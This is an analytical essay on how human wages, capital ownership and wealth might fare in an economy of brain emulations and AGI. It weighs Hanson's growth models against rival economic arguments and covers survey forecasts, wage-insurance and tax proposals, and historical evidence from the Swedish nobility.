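Some customers might always want a human to serve them, perhaps for the status it confers. Hanson models this by keeping the exponent on human-only labour at 0.05 instead of letting it fall to zero. Growth then drops from 45% to about 31% a year, and the doubling time lengthens from 18 to 27 months.

This small change reverses the result for wages. Human workers as a group now receive a fixed 5% of output, so their pay per person grows with the economy, by nearly 30% a year. But wages would start low. If labour's share suddenly fell from 25% to 5%, wages would drop by four-fifths and take between five and six years to recover.

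Such jobs would be scarcer in an em economy than in one with less humanlike machines, because ems would have real people's minds and could write novels or comfort patients. The remaining jobs would be those in which the customer wants a worker with a biological body. The best customers would probably be human owners, since most ems would have little to spend. Humans with assets would then support humans without them through these jobs, and the pay would depend on how rich the owners became.

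### The fraction that humans keep

After ten years of growth at 45%, output is about 90 times as large, and the wage has fallen to one thirty-second of its starting level. Humans who kept the same fraction of the economy would receive about 90 times as much income from it, or about 77 times as much per person after population growth. In a variation where people choose their own hours, Hanson finds that they work less when wages become negligible, though a person with no assets couldn't afford to.

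Humans therefore grow rich only if they "retain a constant fraction of capital", as Hanson states. This fraction can include a claim on machine workers' wages, if humans own the machines or the machines owe them money. But the model doesn't explain why the fraction would stay constant. Hanson imagines a human owner who holds a fixed fraction ε of total output, and nothing in the equations changes ε.

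Humans as a group keep their fraction of all capital only if they save and invest about as well as everyone else, including ems. Hanson gives the example of an investor with logarithmic utility, for whom each further doubling of consumption is worth the same. For such investors, the textbook interest rate equals their impatience plus the growth rate of their consumption. With impatience of 3% and growth of 45%, the interest rate is 48%. An owner who earns 48% and spends 3% of her wealth each year gets richer by 45% a year, as fast as the economy grows. One who spends 10% gets richer by 38% a year, but her fraction of all capital shrinks. Someone whose savings are held in old bonds paying 5% falls behind much faster.

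### How low human wages could go

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a more optimistic result for workers. He studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. Ems would fit that definition.

Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and moving goods, while supplementary work perhaps includes crafts, hospitality and academic economics. As computing power grows, computers come to do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. Output then depends on the economy's computing power plus the computing power it would take to replace its human workers. Each worker earns at most the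 value of the computing power that could replace her. If replacing a lawyer would tie up computers that could produce $100,000 worth of other goods, she can earn up to $100,000.

This also caps pay in jobs left to humans. If a human waiter's pay rose above the cost of an artificial one, restaurants would switch. Hanson's human-only jobs avoid the cap because he assumes that customers won't accept a substitute at any price. Restrepo doubts that customers would be so firm, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could consult a tireless team of artificial ones that knew them perfectly.

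Wages stay flat while the economy grows, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers today together perform about 10^21. Even on the lowest estimate, eight billion brains are several thousand times as powerful as those computers. But the long-run limit for computers may be around 10^54 operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible. Almost all income would go to the owners of computers.

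Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. To prove this, he imagines moving a small, representative group of workers into a zone without AGI, where they work as people did before and produce as much. If the wider economy is efficient, moving them can't increase total output, so they must have been contributing at least that much outside the zone. Since competitive wages equal workers' contributions, their combined pay can't have fallen. Individual workers' wages can still fall, and some would fall suddenly when a new program took over the last task at which the worker's skill was scarce.

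The proof requires that computing power and human skill be the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if land or energy is scarce too, the workers in the zone have to compete for it with the AGI economy, and total wages can fall.

Barnett (2025) starts from that scarcity in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI. Barnett argues that AGI workers might multiply much faster than the equipment they need. Computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Even if equipment kept up, the supply of land would not.

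With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for equipment and 0.1 for land, a hundredfold rise in the number of workers, human and artificial, cuts wages by 84% if nothing else changes. If equipment also rises a hundredfold, wages fall by 37%, because all those workers and machines still share the same land. Better technology could make up the difference, and Barnett thinks it might do so for many years after AGI arrives. But he argues that technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

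When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and the supply of labour shrinks. Artificial workers would remove this floor if they needed less energy than a human. They could also bid up the price of land used to grow food. Barnett puts the chance that human wages crash below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses informed by the argument, not results of a model. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

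Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, help explain why these forecasts differ. They restate Hanson's model with equipment, labour and land as the inputs. Without land, each new machine worker who arrives with a matching amount of equipment produces as much as the last, so the wage stays level. With fixed land, each new worker has less of it, and the wage eventually falls to zero while land rents rise as fast as output. The result also depends on technology. In a further version, wages stagnate instead of falling if technology improves only equipment and machine workers never get cheaper.

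The exponents in Hanson's example add up to 0.77. He kept the sum below 1 to prevent growth from accelerating without limit, and Trammell and Korinek in effect attribute the shortfall to land. Restrepo's model has no such shortfall, and an extra computer always adds at least a certain amount to output, so computing power never becomes too cheap to support the old wage. As in Peter St Onge's case, the rent on computers rises towards the wage.

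It seems safer to expect wages to fall in an em economy. Output would grow about a thousandfold during the em era, and Restrepo's guarantee would hold only if usable land, energy and materials kept pace. He points out that AGI could help expand their supply, but keeping pace would require a very large expansion within a year or two.

The same scarcity that hurts workers would enrich the owners of scarce resources. Restrepo notes that even when wages fall, the sum of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources still rises. He finds this reassuring because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But people can sell land, and many have none, so workers can't be sure of gaining from higher rents.

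### Could output double every month?

How rich human owners became would depend on how fast the economy grew. The monthly doubling in Hanson's book would multiply output by 4,096 in a year, compared with about 1.6 for the 45% growth in his 2001 example.

Besides machine shops, Hanson points to 3D printers as evidence that factories can copy themselves this quickly. In a passage quoted by Caplan on Econlib, he describes printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce in a week. If it took ten times as long, reproduction would take five weeks. In the same passage, he also derives a doubling time of one week to one month from past jumps in growth.

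Caplan expects bottlenecks from zoning and scarce resources, and also from any crucial task that ems were bad at, since biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Hanson accepts that such obstacles would delay the em economy, as they delayed farming and industry, but his book is mainly about what happens after people overcome them. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that Caplan seemed to accept that standard models allow much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers, and that each past jump took less than one doubling time of the older economy.

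Caplan replied on Econlib that an economy would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks" to double output every month, since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He considered a one-in-a-million chance of such growth generous, even if ems arrived. He thought Hanson was applying growth theory mechanically to a situation it was never designed for. He predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with Caplan over Hanson. In another Econlib post that month, he wrote that the world economy will never double in a single year, whatever happens with AI.

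Hanson's production function lets plentiful inputs substitute fairly well for scarce ones, which is why human-only jobs lengthened the doubling time only from 18 to 27 months. Inputs may be harder to replace than he assumes. Trammell and Korinek show that, in that case, output eventually grows only as fast as the slowest-growing essential input. A single job that ems couldn't do might then limit the growth of the whole economy.

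If one job still required humans, labour's share of income would depend heavily on which job it was. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Mookherjee and Ray in which robots can do all ordinary work but humans are still needed to make robots. In that case, growth eventually stops and human labour ends up with almost all the income. If robots become good enough at making robots for the process to sustain itself, growth continues and labour's share falls to zero. By assumption, ems could do nearly any job, including designing and building computers, so they would remove most bottlenecks caused by a shortage of people.

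Ems would not remove the physical bottlenecks. An em running at 1,000 times human speed could plan a power station in a morning, but the concrete would take as long to set as it does now. Machine shops and printers are weak evidence about a whole economy, because they buy their steel, chips and electricity from elsewhere. If a printer can print only half of its own parts and the other half take a year to make, it needs a year to reproduce. For output to double every month, even the slowest essential industry would have to double in about a month, and Hanson has shown this only for a few fast industries.

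Caplan's position also has a gap. For ems not even to double the growth rate, the remaining bottlenecks would have to limit growth almost as tightly as today's do, even though labour would no longer be scarce. He supports this with common sense but no measurements. Trammell and Korinek cite a more open-minded assessment by Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave about a 50% chance that AGI, if developed this century, would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. Hanson's 2001 example also has a tenfold jump in the growth rate.

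### What economists expect

No survey seems to have tested Caplan's 95% by asking economists about ems, but a recent one asked about very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with outstanding records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent.

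In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2045–2049 was 3.5% assuming the scenario happened, and 2.5% without that assumption. The AI experts' median forecast under the scenario was 5.3%.

| Group | Median growth in 2045–2049, rapid scenario | Typical 10th to 90th percentile |
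|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Top forecasters | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' reasons. Businesses took decades to make good use of electricity and computers. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Several economists doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

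These answers favour Caplan. Even the economists' typical high-end forecast of 7% implies a doubling time of about ten years. But the scenario is milder than Hanson's, because it leaves some work to humans and includes a warning to respondents that regulation or social norms could delay the use of AI. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

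The Financial Times published a survey of 94 economists in October 2026. According to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 54% of them expected AI to bring significant growth to many or nearly all of the G20 economies within ten years. The result concerns how widely the gains will spread, so it provides little evidence about explosive growth.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas make the bottleneck argument in more detail. They accept that AI abilities are exploding and that an ordinary textbook model can turn this into explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that American output per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. They argue that growth will explode only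 if automation spreads quickly through the whole economy and speeds up research, people keep spending heavily on the things machines make, firms find buyers and invest, and cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.

Some of this is already assumed in the em scenario, where ems do nearly all work, including research. Moll and Imas also stress that AI is different from adding a million workers to the economy, but copying ems could fairly be described that way. Their worries about scarce materials and a lack of buyers apply to ems as much as to any other AI.

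Theorists remain divided too. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites recent work by Jones that contrasts futures of explosive growth with futures in which bottlenecks limit growth, and recent work by Davidson on the demanding conditions under which automated research would make growth explode.

The speed of growth determines how long human owners would take to make up for lost wages. Pay for work, including returns to education, is roughly 60% of income in rich countries. If humans lost all of it at once but kept a constant fraction of all other income, output would have to grow to two and a half times its initial level before their total income recovered.

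| Growth assumption | Doubling time | Time to make up for lost wages |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' median, rapid AI (3.5%) | 20 years | 27 years |
| AI experts' median, rapid AI (5.3%) | 13 years | 18 years |
| Hanson's 2001 example (45%) | 18 months | 2 years |
| Hanson's book | 1 month | 6 weeks |

These times would be shorter if humans had a claim on em wages, and longer if the human share of capital shrank. At the growth rates most economists expect, many people would spend the rest of their lives poorer than they had been as workers. Even in Hanson's 2001 example, humanity as a whole would need other income or savings for the first two years, and people with no assets would still have nothing afterward.

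## How emulations' output could reach human owners, and how much they would keep

An em on a subsistence wage spends nearly everything it earns. In the invented example of the contract lawyers, B's 91,000 copies together earn $100 million a year. They pay about $36 million for their computers and $55 million for energy, cooling and upkeep, and keep $9 million. Clients pay all of this money as wages, but most of it ends up with the owners of computers, power stations and land.

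### Two ways to count an em's wage

Hanson predicts in his chapter summaries that wages will take a larger fraction of world income than they do today. Restrepo concludes that labour's share will fall to zero. Most of the difference between these forecasts comes from how each economist would count an em's pay.

A statistician who treats B's copies as people records $100 million of wages. The copies spend $91 million of this on computing, energy and upkeep, much as workers today rent homes and buy food. The statistician counts that spending as further output, so wages are at least 52% of total output. A statistician who treats the copies as a law firm's equipment counts only the $100 million that clients paid, treats the $91 million as the cost of running the machines, and records no wages. Apart from the $9 million that the copies keep, the money ends up with the same people in both cases.

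Restrepo uses "labour income" only for human workers' pay, so he in effect counts ems as equipment. Forethought's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (March 2026) also concludes that human labour's share of income will probably approach zero. It would matter little to typical workers if the share instead settled below 5%, or if a few top entertainers kept it higher. Any of these outcomes would be a large change, since wages have kept roughly the same share of income for hundreds of years, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. The change may have begun, since Fortune (2026) reports that American workers' share of income is at its lowest on record.

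Owners couldn't spend everything the ems paid them. Part of the energy bill would pay other ems to run the power stations, and those ems would pass most of it on again. Computers also lose value. If their prices halved every two years and the interest rate were 5%, seven-eighths of the rent on a computer would only make up for its falling price, leaving one-eighth as a real return. At the 48% interest rate in Hanson's growth example, nearly three-fifths of the rent would be a real return. Fast growth would therefore help human owners even if ems paid the same share of their wages in rent.

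### Rent, loans, shares and ownership

The simplest way to earn money from ems would be to own what they rent. Someone who owned only chip factories would earn nothing from the roughly half of that rent that goes to energy and cooling. Land is harder to judge. If ems crowd into a few cities, land there could become enormously valuable while a house elsewhere gained little from em demand. Hanson told io9 that ems would first flourish in the few places that adopted them quickly. Nobody knows which places those would be, so his old advice to buy real estate would work much better for some buyers than for others.

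Humans could also lend ems the money to buy their computers. In 1994 Hanson argued that a large fraction of em wages could go to repaying such loans if ems competed hard enough with each other and the law didn't restrict investors too much. Lenders would need a way to discourage default by borrowers who can copy themselves. Hanson suggested refusing to lend to any em if another copy in its clan had defaulted on purpose, or lending to the clan as a whole. Courts would have to allow one copy to suffer for what another had done. Lenders would also compete with each other, so they should expect to earn only the going interest rate.

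A shareholder receives what a firm has left after paying its workers, lenders and suppliers. Caplan wrote on Econlib that robots in Hanson's scenario would dominate humans no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders today. Broad stock funds would also be the easiest investment for most savers, but they might not cover enough of the new economy. Hanson predicts in his summaries that private firms will get more support than they do now, and that clans will finance their members and buy into the firms that employ them. If a clan used its own savings to start a company and never listed it on a stock exchange, a human with an index fund would own none of it.

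The abstract of Hanson's chapter on humans also lists patents among the things humans could own. A patent on a better cooling pipe could earn a fee from every em city that used the pipe, but only until the patent expired. Its twenty-year term would be very long in an economy that doubles monthly, and em inventors would probably produce most of the useful patents within weeks.

Finally, humans could own the ems themselves. Caplan described this arrangement in a post for Econlib (2011), five years before Hanson's book. He and Hanson had agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but that humans would still live well because they would own "land, capital, and vast numbers of robots". Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, the economist who argued that growing populations make people richer. Owning B's copies would bring in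 only the $9 million that the copies would otherwise keep. This could matter more over time, because the ems would otherwise use that money to buy assets of their own.

Humans who owned nothing that ems needed could still benefit as customers from lower prices if they had some income, since $100 million would hire 91 times as many lawyers as before.

### Getting out of wages in time

All of these channels pay people who already own assets when their wages disappear. In his summaries, Hanson advises, "To survive in an em world, diversify your assets away from wages." Most people would find this hard, because their main asset is their ability to work, which they can't easily sell.

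Hanson's 1994 solution was to let workers sell some of their future wages. A 30-year-old who earns $50,000 a year could sell a tenth of all wages until 65. At 5% interest, $5,000 a year for 35 years is worth about $82,000 today, which the worker could put into a global fund. If emulations arrive ten years later and end the worker's wages, the buyer stops receiving payments but the worker still has the fund. A buyer who saw a 1% chance of this each year would offer about $72,000, and the price would fall further as the danger became more obvious.

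Selling wages can move the loss from a wage collapse to people better able to bear it, but it can't protect humanity as a whole, because somebody has to own the wages when they collapse. An investor with a large portfolio would lose a little on the purchased wages and gain a great deal on their other investments. Hanson saw practical obstacles, such as tax laws that encourage people to put most of their savings into one house. He also worried that people who could diversify would choose not to, and then demand that politicians fix their mistake.

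Hanson later proposed something closer to insurance in his post *Robots took most jobs insurance*. An ordinary insurer would probably go bankrupt if nearly every worker in the world made a claim at once, so his scheme sets the money aside beforehand. It begins with a precise definition of the disaster, such as labour force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before some fixed date. A fund then buys global shares, bonds and real estate, and splits each unit into two certificates. Workers buy the certificate that becomes the whole unit if the disaster happens, and investors buy the one that becomes the whole unit if it doesn't.

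Suppose a unit costs $100 and buyers think there is a 10% chance that machines will take most jobs by the fixed date. The workers' certificate should cost about $10 and the investors' about $90. If the jobs disappear by then, the worker owns a unit that cost $100, whatever it is now worth. If they don't, the investor has paid $90 for something worth $100 and the worker has lost $10. As the date approached, workers would switch to certificates with later dates. Anyone could also use the current prices to estimate when machines might take most jobs.

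Hanson estimated that insuring a job that pays $30,000 a year would cost about $300 a year, assuming a 1% chance each year of losing it. That premium covers the loss of one year's pay, but emulations would take the job permanently. The assets a worker would need to replace that pay permanently depend on the returns available after the job is lost.

| What assets earn after the jobs disappear | Assets needed to spend $30,000 a year without running down | Yearly cost of insurance at a 1% risk |
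|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $600,000 | $6,000 |
| 48% a year (Hanson's 2001 example) | $62,500 | $625 |
| Doubling every month | $3,600 | $36 |

The insurance is therefore very cheap if Hanson is right about growth. If ems took the jobs but the economy grew as slowly as most economists expect, the insurance would cost a fifth of the worker's pay. Investors might also charge more than the expected payout for taking the risk.

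The definition of the disaster also needs care. If participation took twelve years to fall below 10%, the certificates in Hanson's example would pay nothing. They would also pay nothing if statisticians counted ems as part of the labour force, since nearly all ems work. A slow decline may be the smaller worry, since Hanson told Klein, in the interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, that the em revolution could happen within five years of starting. He recommended making sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance.

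Nobody seems to have tried the scheme. Hanson complained that he had never persuaded anyone who says they are very worried about AI to pursue it. He also thought regulations might forbid selling such certificates to workers, and suggested that technology firms could buy them for their employees and cities for their citizens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance.

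### Taxing the copies

In 1994, Hanson's fallback for people who hadn't prepared was a tax on ems and their copies. He thought it would slow the growth of total wealth but still leave it growing faster than without ems. Governments would have to work out who had lost and by how much, and he noted that they had often failed to arrange such compensation in the past.

A tax on copies might not take much from the copies themselves. If the government charged $50 a year for each of B's copies, B would refuse to make more of them until the wage had risen from $1,100 to $1,150, because she insists on having $100 left over. If clients still spent $100 million, there would be about 87,000 copies instead of 91,000, and the tax would raise $4.3 million. Clients would bear the tax by getting less legal work for their money. This weakens Hanson's objection that the tax would take from the poor to pay the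 rich, although some copies would never exist because of it.

Location is a bigger problem. In the insurance post, Hanson warned that taxing some local citizens to support others can fail badly if the region falls behind. A country with no em cities would have few copies to tax, and one that taxed too heavily might lose its ems to a neighbour.

The economist Ioana Marinescu has proposed a public safety net for job losses from AI that could be adapted to ems. *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*, a podcast's introduction to the proposal, describes two tiers. Workers who lose their jobs while others are still available would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and insurance against lower pay. If the jobs didn't come back, everyone would get a "Digital Dividend" funded by a small tax on the digital sector. Only the dividend would be much use to humans in the em era, because a lender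 could train an em to do any job a human could retrain for.

### How fast the human share could shrink

Even humans who bought the right assets would own a shrinking part of the economy if some of the new wealth went to ems. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, a fixed fraction of the human wealth share passes to non-human owners. This fraction is the leakage. If it is 10%, humans who owned everything at the start own 90% after one doubling, 81% after two, and so on. The economy is twice as big each time, so after n doublings

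human wealth = starting wealth × (2 × (1 − leakage))^n

Hanson expects about ten doublings, based on the length of past eras. Two years of monthly doubling, the long end of his forecast, would give twenty-four.

| Leakage per doubling | Human share after 10 doublings | Human wealth multiplied by | Human share after 24 doublings | Human wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 | 79% | 13 million |
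| 10% | 35% | 357 | 8% | 1.3 million |
| 30% | 3% | 29 | 0.02% | 3,200 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.000006% | 1 |

Humans can thus lose nearly all of their share of the economy and still become far richer. At 10% leakage, they would own a twelfth of the economy after two years and have over a million times their original wealth. They would also go from owning everything to being minority shareholders in about seven months, which would affect their influence in ways the wealth column doesn't measure.

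The break-even point is 50% because when an economy doubles, half of the wealth at the end is new. If ems got all the new wealth and humans kept all the old, the human share would halve and human wealth would stay the same. Humans as a group would become poorer only if they lost some of what they already had, because they spent it, it became worthless, or someone took it.

By the same reasoning, leakage depends on em wages. If saved wages pay for one-fifth of all new wealth, and existing owners, human and em, get the rest in proportion to what they already own, leakage is half of one-fifth, or 10%. If ems earned barely above subsistence, they could save very little, and leakage from this source might be 1% or less. It would be higher if wages stayed at several times subsistence, or if em founders kept most of the shares in new companies. Europe's landed aristocracies lost their dominance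 partly because other people owned so much of the new industry.

Human spending adds to the leakage, and it matters much more when growth is slow. In Hanson's 2001 example, an owner who spends 10% of her wealth each year loses about 10% of her share per doubling. If the economy doubled monthly, she would lose less than 1% per doubling with the same spending. If the economy instead grew by 3.5% a year, her assets earned 5%, and she spent only 4%, each doubling would take about 20 years. Over that time her wealth would grow by about a fifth, but she would lose 39% of her share. Leakage as low as 1% is hard to believe unless growth is extremely fast or humans spend very little.

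People might save more than they do now. Hanson argued in 1994 that interest rates would rise with the speed of the emulations, and that slower people would be "much more tempted to save". Someone whose money doubled every month could pay for two holidays by postponing one for a month. Probably not everyone would respond to this, and people who had just lost their jobs might not be able to wait.

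The formula also assumes that human assets keep their value when ems arrive, but many wouldn't. An office tower is worth little if workers meet in virtual reality, and loans that people planned to repay from their wages might never be repaid. Growth could make up for a single loss of this kind. If four-fifths of all human wealth vanished on the first day, ten doublings at 10% leakage would still leave humans 71 times as rich as before. That figure is for humans as a whole, and a person who had invested everything in one office building would have little left to grow.

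### What the extra wealth would buy

Humans who became 357 times richer couldn't necessarily buy 357 times as much of everything. Em factories could make enough clothes, medicines and computers to match the growth in wealth, but they couldn't make more land. If land prices rose in step with total wealth, the amount of land humans could buy would depend on their share of that wealth. After ten doublings at 10% leakage, humans as a group could then buy about a third as much land as at the start.

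A reader of Caplan's 2011 post expected land rents to go so high that even "exorbitant" would be too mild a word. People who owned enough land to live on and feed themselves would be all right, but the rest would have trouble paying the rent. Cheap synthetic food would help, but people would still need somewhere to live.

The same worry also appears in the debate over data centres. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that the basic danger is that others outbid humans for scarce natural resources, rather than that humans become obsolete. It recommends either sharing AI income so that people can keep up with the bidding, or reserving enough resources for human use. Voters may already notice some of this bidding. In a Gallup poll quoted in the post, 18% of respondents opposed to data centres gave water use as a reason, 18% gave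 energy use, and 15% gave higher utility bills.

Land far from em cities might stay affordable as long as ems did not buy or use it. Energy prices would be harder to shield from em demand, since ems would buy power from anywhere that could supply them. Humans who owned their homes and a share of the power supply would have some protection against rising land and energy prices, but tenants whose savings were in cash would have none.

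### People who own almost nothing

The arithmetic so far leaves out how unequally wealth is divided among humans. In 2021 the richest tenth of the world's adults owned about 76% of household wealth, and the poorest half owned about 2%, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*. Adults in the poorest half owned around $4,100 on average. Many people have less than this or are in debt, and much of what the others own is land, housing and household goods, which may not rise in value as an em economy grows.

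Some writers think small holdings would be enough to live on. *Life after work*, published by Mechanize, a company whose business is automating jobs, points out that most families have some retirement savings or real estate, and predicts that in a dramatically richer world even a little capital would pay for a comfortable retirement. It says people with a negligible amount might be "out of luck", facing dreary lives or even starvation. Whether a small holding is enough depends on how fast it grows. If assets doubled every month, a starting fund of $3,600 could support spending of $30,000 a year, but at a 5% annual return it would last about six weeks.

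Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* similarly separates owners from everyone else. According to *Superintelligence 17*, another guide from the online reading group, he reasons that if substitutes for human workers are cheap, regulation is light and property is secure, capital earns all of the income, and that income is very large. People who own capital become very wealthy, and a small fraction of their wealth, given through charity or redistribution, could support the people who own no capital.

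After enough growth, even a small share of owners' wealth could provide a large sum for everyone else. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers a case in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people in other countries. After their wealth had doubled 16 times, that 1% would come to $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take 16 months if their wealth doubled every month, but 320 years if it doubled every 20 years. After ten doublings, the same 1% would pay about $8,000 each, which is a lot of money in much of the world but not enough to live on permanently.

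No one would be economically obliged to support humans without assets. Hanson told io9 that such humans "may or may not get charity from other humans", and that charity from ems might focus on offering humans the chance to become ems. That would poorly suit a person who wanted to go on living as before. It would also be of doubtful value to a person of ordinary ability, because an em that nobody wanted to hire would need charity too, although it could live much more cheaply.

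A government could make the payments compulsory. It would not have to tax ems separately first, because a tax on land or company profits would draw on the same income. Mechanize calculates that if tax revenue rose in proportion to the growth it expects, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Someone in a country with no ems and few foreign investments would have no claim on this money.

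Bostrom warns that if every new person gets an equal payment from a common pool, the people most inclined to reproduce will multiply until the payment is barely enough to live on. With ems this could happen almost immediately. Suppose 10% of output is divided equally among everyone, ems included, and output grows a thousandfold in the first ten months. Anyone who can borrow the price of a few computers can still create a few more claimants. One member of the reading group observed that continually redistributing away from groups that limit their numbers guarantees the crowded, poor world that many supporters of redistribution want to avoid.

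Leaving ems out of the scheme would protect the payments for a while. A community in which every couple had nine children, like Hanson's Hutterites, would grow to 4.5 times its size in a generation. An economy that doubled every month would grow by more than that within three months. But an economy that grew by 3.5% a year would reach only 2.4 times its size in 25 years, so the payment per person would fall if the whole population had families that large. Few people do now, though artificial wombs could make very large families easier to have.

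Bostrom's remedy is for children to receive their resources from their parents instead of the pool. Parents who wanted another child would then have to divide their own wealth further. This would limit population growth, but children born to people with no capital would start with none.

The guide to his chapter quotes a different proposal, in which the government buys every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18 and prevents them from selling it immediately. People would then own capital while their labour was still worth something, and would gain from the rise in asset prices when ems arrived. But if the scheme continued for each new generation, it would become a common pool. A single distribution to everyone alive before ems arrived would avoid that problem, but later children would depend on what their parents had kept.

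## What history shows about owners who do not work

A portfolio that a government buys for every citizen at 18 is worth little if a later government can cancel it. For as long as there have been written records, some people have lived on property while others worked. The history of those owners is the nearest thing to direct evidence about whether humans could keep their property in an em economy. None of them faced ems, so each example is useful only to the extent that it resembles the em case.

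### Hanson's retirees

Hanson hopes that shared institutions and personal ties would protect human owners the way they protect retirees today. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson concedes that workers today expect to retire, but "ems don't expect to become human". He replies that ems would retire too, and would then be vulnerable in much the same ways as humans.

The reply has some force, because an em who let courts strip idle humans of their shares would have reason to fear losing its own in old age. But it assumes that ems couldn't rob one group and spare the other. In 1972 Idi Amin's government expelled Uganda's Asian minority and gave more than 5,000 of their firms and farms to other people, without abolishing property for everyone else. The economy suffered badly afterwards, as Hanson's point about shared institutions would predict, but that prospect had not deterred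 Amin.

Retirees also vote. In the 2020 American election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 to 74 turned out, compared with about half of those under 25. In rich countries, public payments provide more than half of older people's income on average, so workers support retirees as well as leaving them alone. Retirement savings have been less secure than this suggests. Argentina's government took over private pension accounts worth nearly $30 billion in 2008, and two years later Hungary's began taking over most of the roughly $14 billion in private accounts there. Both offered state pensions in exchange. Most of the savers were still working, and existing pensioners kept receiving their money. Human owners would have votes in their own countries, but perhaps not in the em cities where their companies operated. If each copy had a vote there, a clan could quickly outvote them by making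 more copies.

Most retirees have children or former colleagues who still work, but few humans would have such ties to ems. If 1,000 scanned people each had 100 close relatives and friends, only 100,000 of eight billion humans would be close to anyone whose copies ran the economy. Those ties might last longer than the speed of em life suggests, because a clan can replace a worn-out em with a copy from an early backup, which would remember its human parents as well as the first one did. Human generations forget their ancestors, but a clan could avoid this by repeatedly restarting from the same childhood memories.

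### What happened to the Swedish nobility

Europe's landed aristocracies are a closer precedent for human investors in an em economy than today's retirees, who have not had to hold on to their wealth through a comparable change. The aristocracies entered the Industrial Revolution with much of the capital and much of the political power, and they lived largely on rent, but the new wealth came mostly from things they didn't own. They did not stay on top, which suggests that capital and power are not enough to do so.

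Sweden has unusually good records for checking this, because officials listed the belongings of nearly every noble who died. Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (*The Wealth of the Richest*, 2017) used more than 200 of these lists for each of four years between 1750 and 1900, along with about 4,000 for commoners. They adjusted the figures for age, since people who die in a given year are on average older than the living. The table leaves out 1800 because they consider the nobles' share of total wealth unreliable for that year.

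| Swedish nobles | 1750 | 1850 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all private wealth | 29% | 10% | 5% |
| Average noble's wealth, compared with the average Swede's | 60 times | 29 times | 19 times |
| Low nobility: part of wealth in loans, shares and bonds | 23% | 31% | 53% |
| High nobility: part of wealth in rural land | 37% | 50% | 69% |

The nobles made up less than half a per cent of the population throughout. Their share of the country's wealth fell by five-sixths in 150 years, the sort of decline leakage would produce. But most did not become poor. The price of land in the sample rose about 19-fold between 1800 and 1900, while consumer prices rose a little over threefold. A family that kept average land for the whole century would have ended it nearly six times as rich in real terms.

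Counts and barons came to depend more on land, and they pulled further ahead of untitled nobles, who moved from land into securities. Thure Freidenfelt, an untitled noble and district judge who died in Stockholm in 1900, owned no land but had shares in six companies, including a railway, a tube mill and a milk seller. The shares were worth about 68 years of a sawmill worker's wages. The three richest nobles in the 1900 sample were all great landowners, although one also ran a copper works. Bengtsson and colleagues suspect that untitled nobles bought securities because the big, profitable estates weren't for sale, so the figures don't prove that securities were the worse investment.

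Many nobles did much worse than the average for their class. About a tenth were poorer than the average Swede in 1750, and about 40% were in 1900. Human owners could likewise grow richer on average while a large minority fell behind.

Land may not protect human owners as it protected the counts, whose farmland became more valuable because growing towns needed food. Ems don't eat, so their growth would raise a farm's value only if they wanted its site, minerals or sunlight, or if rich humans competed for it.

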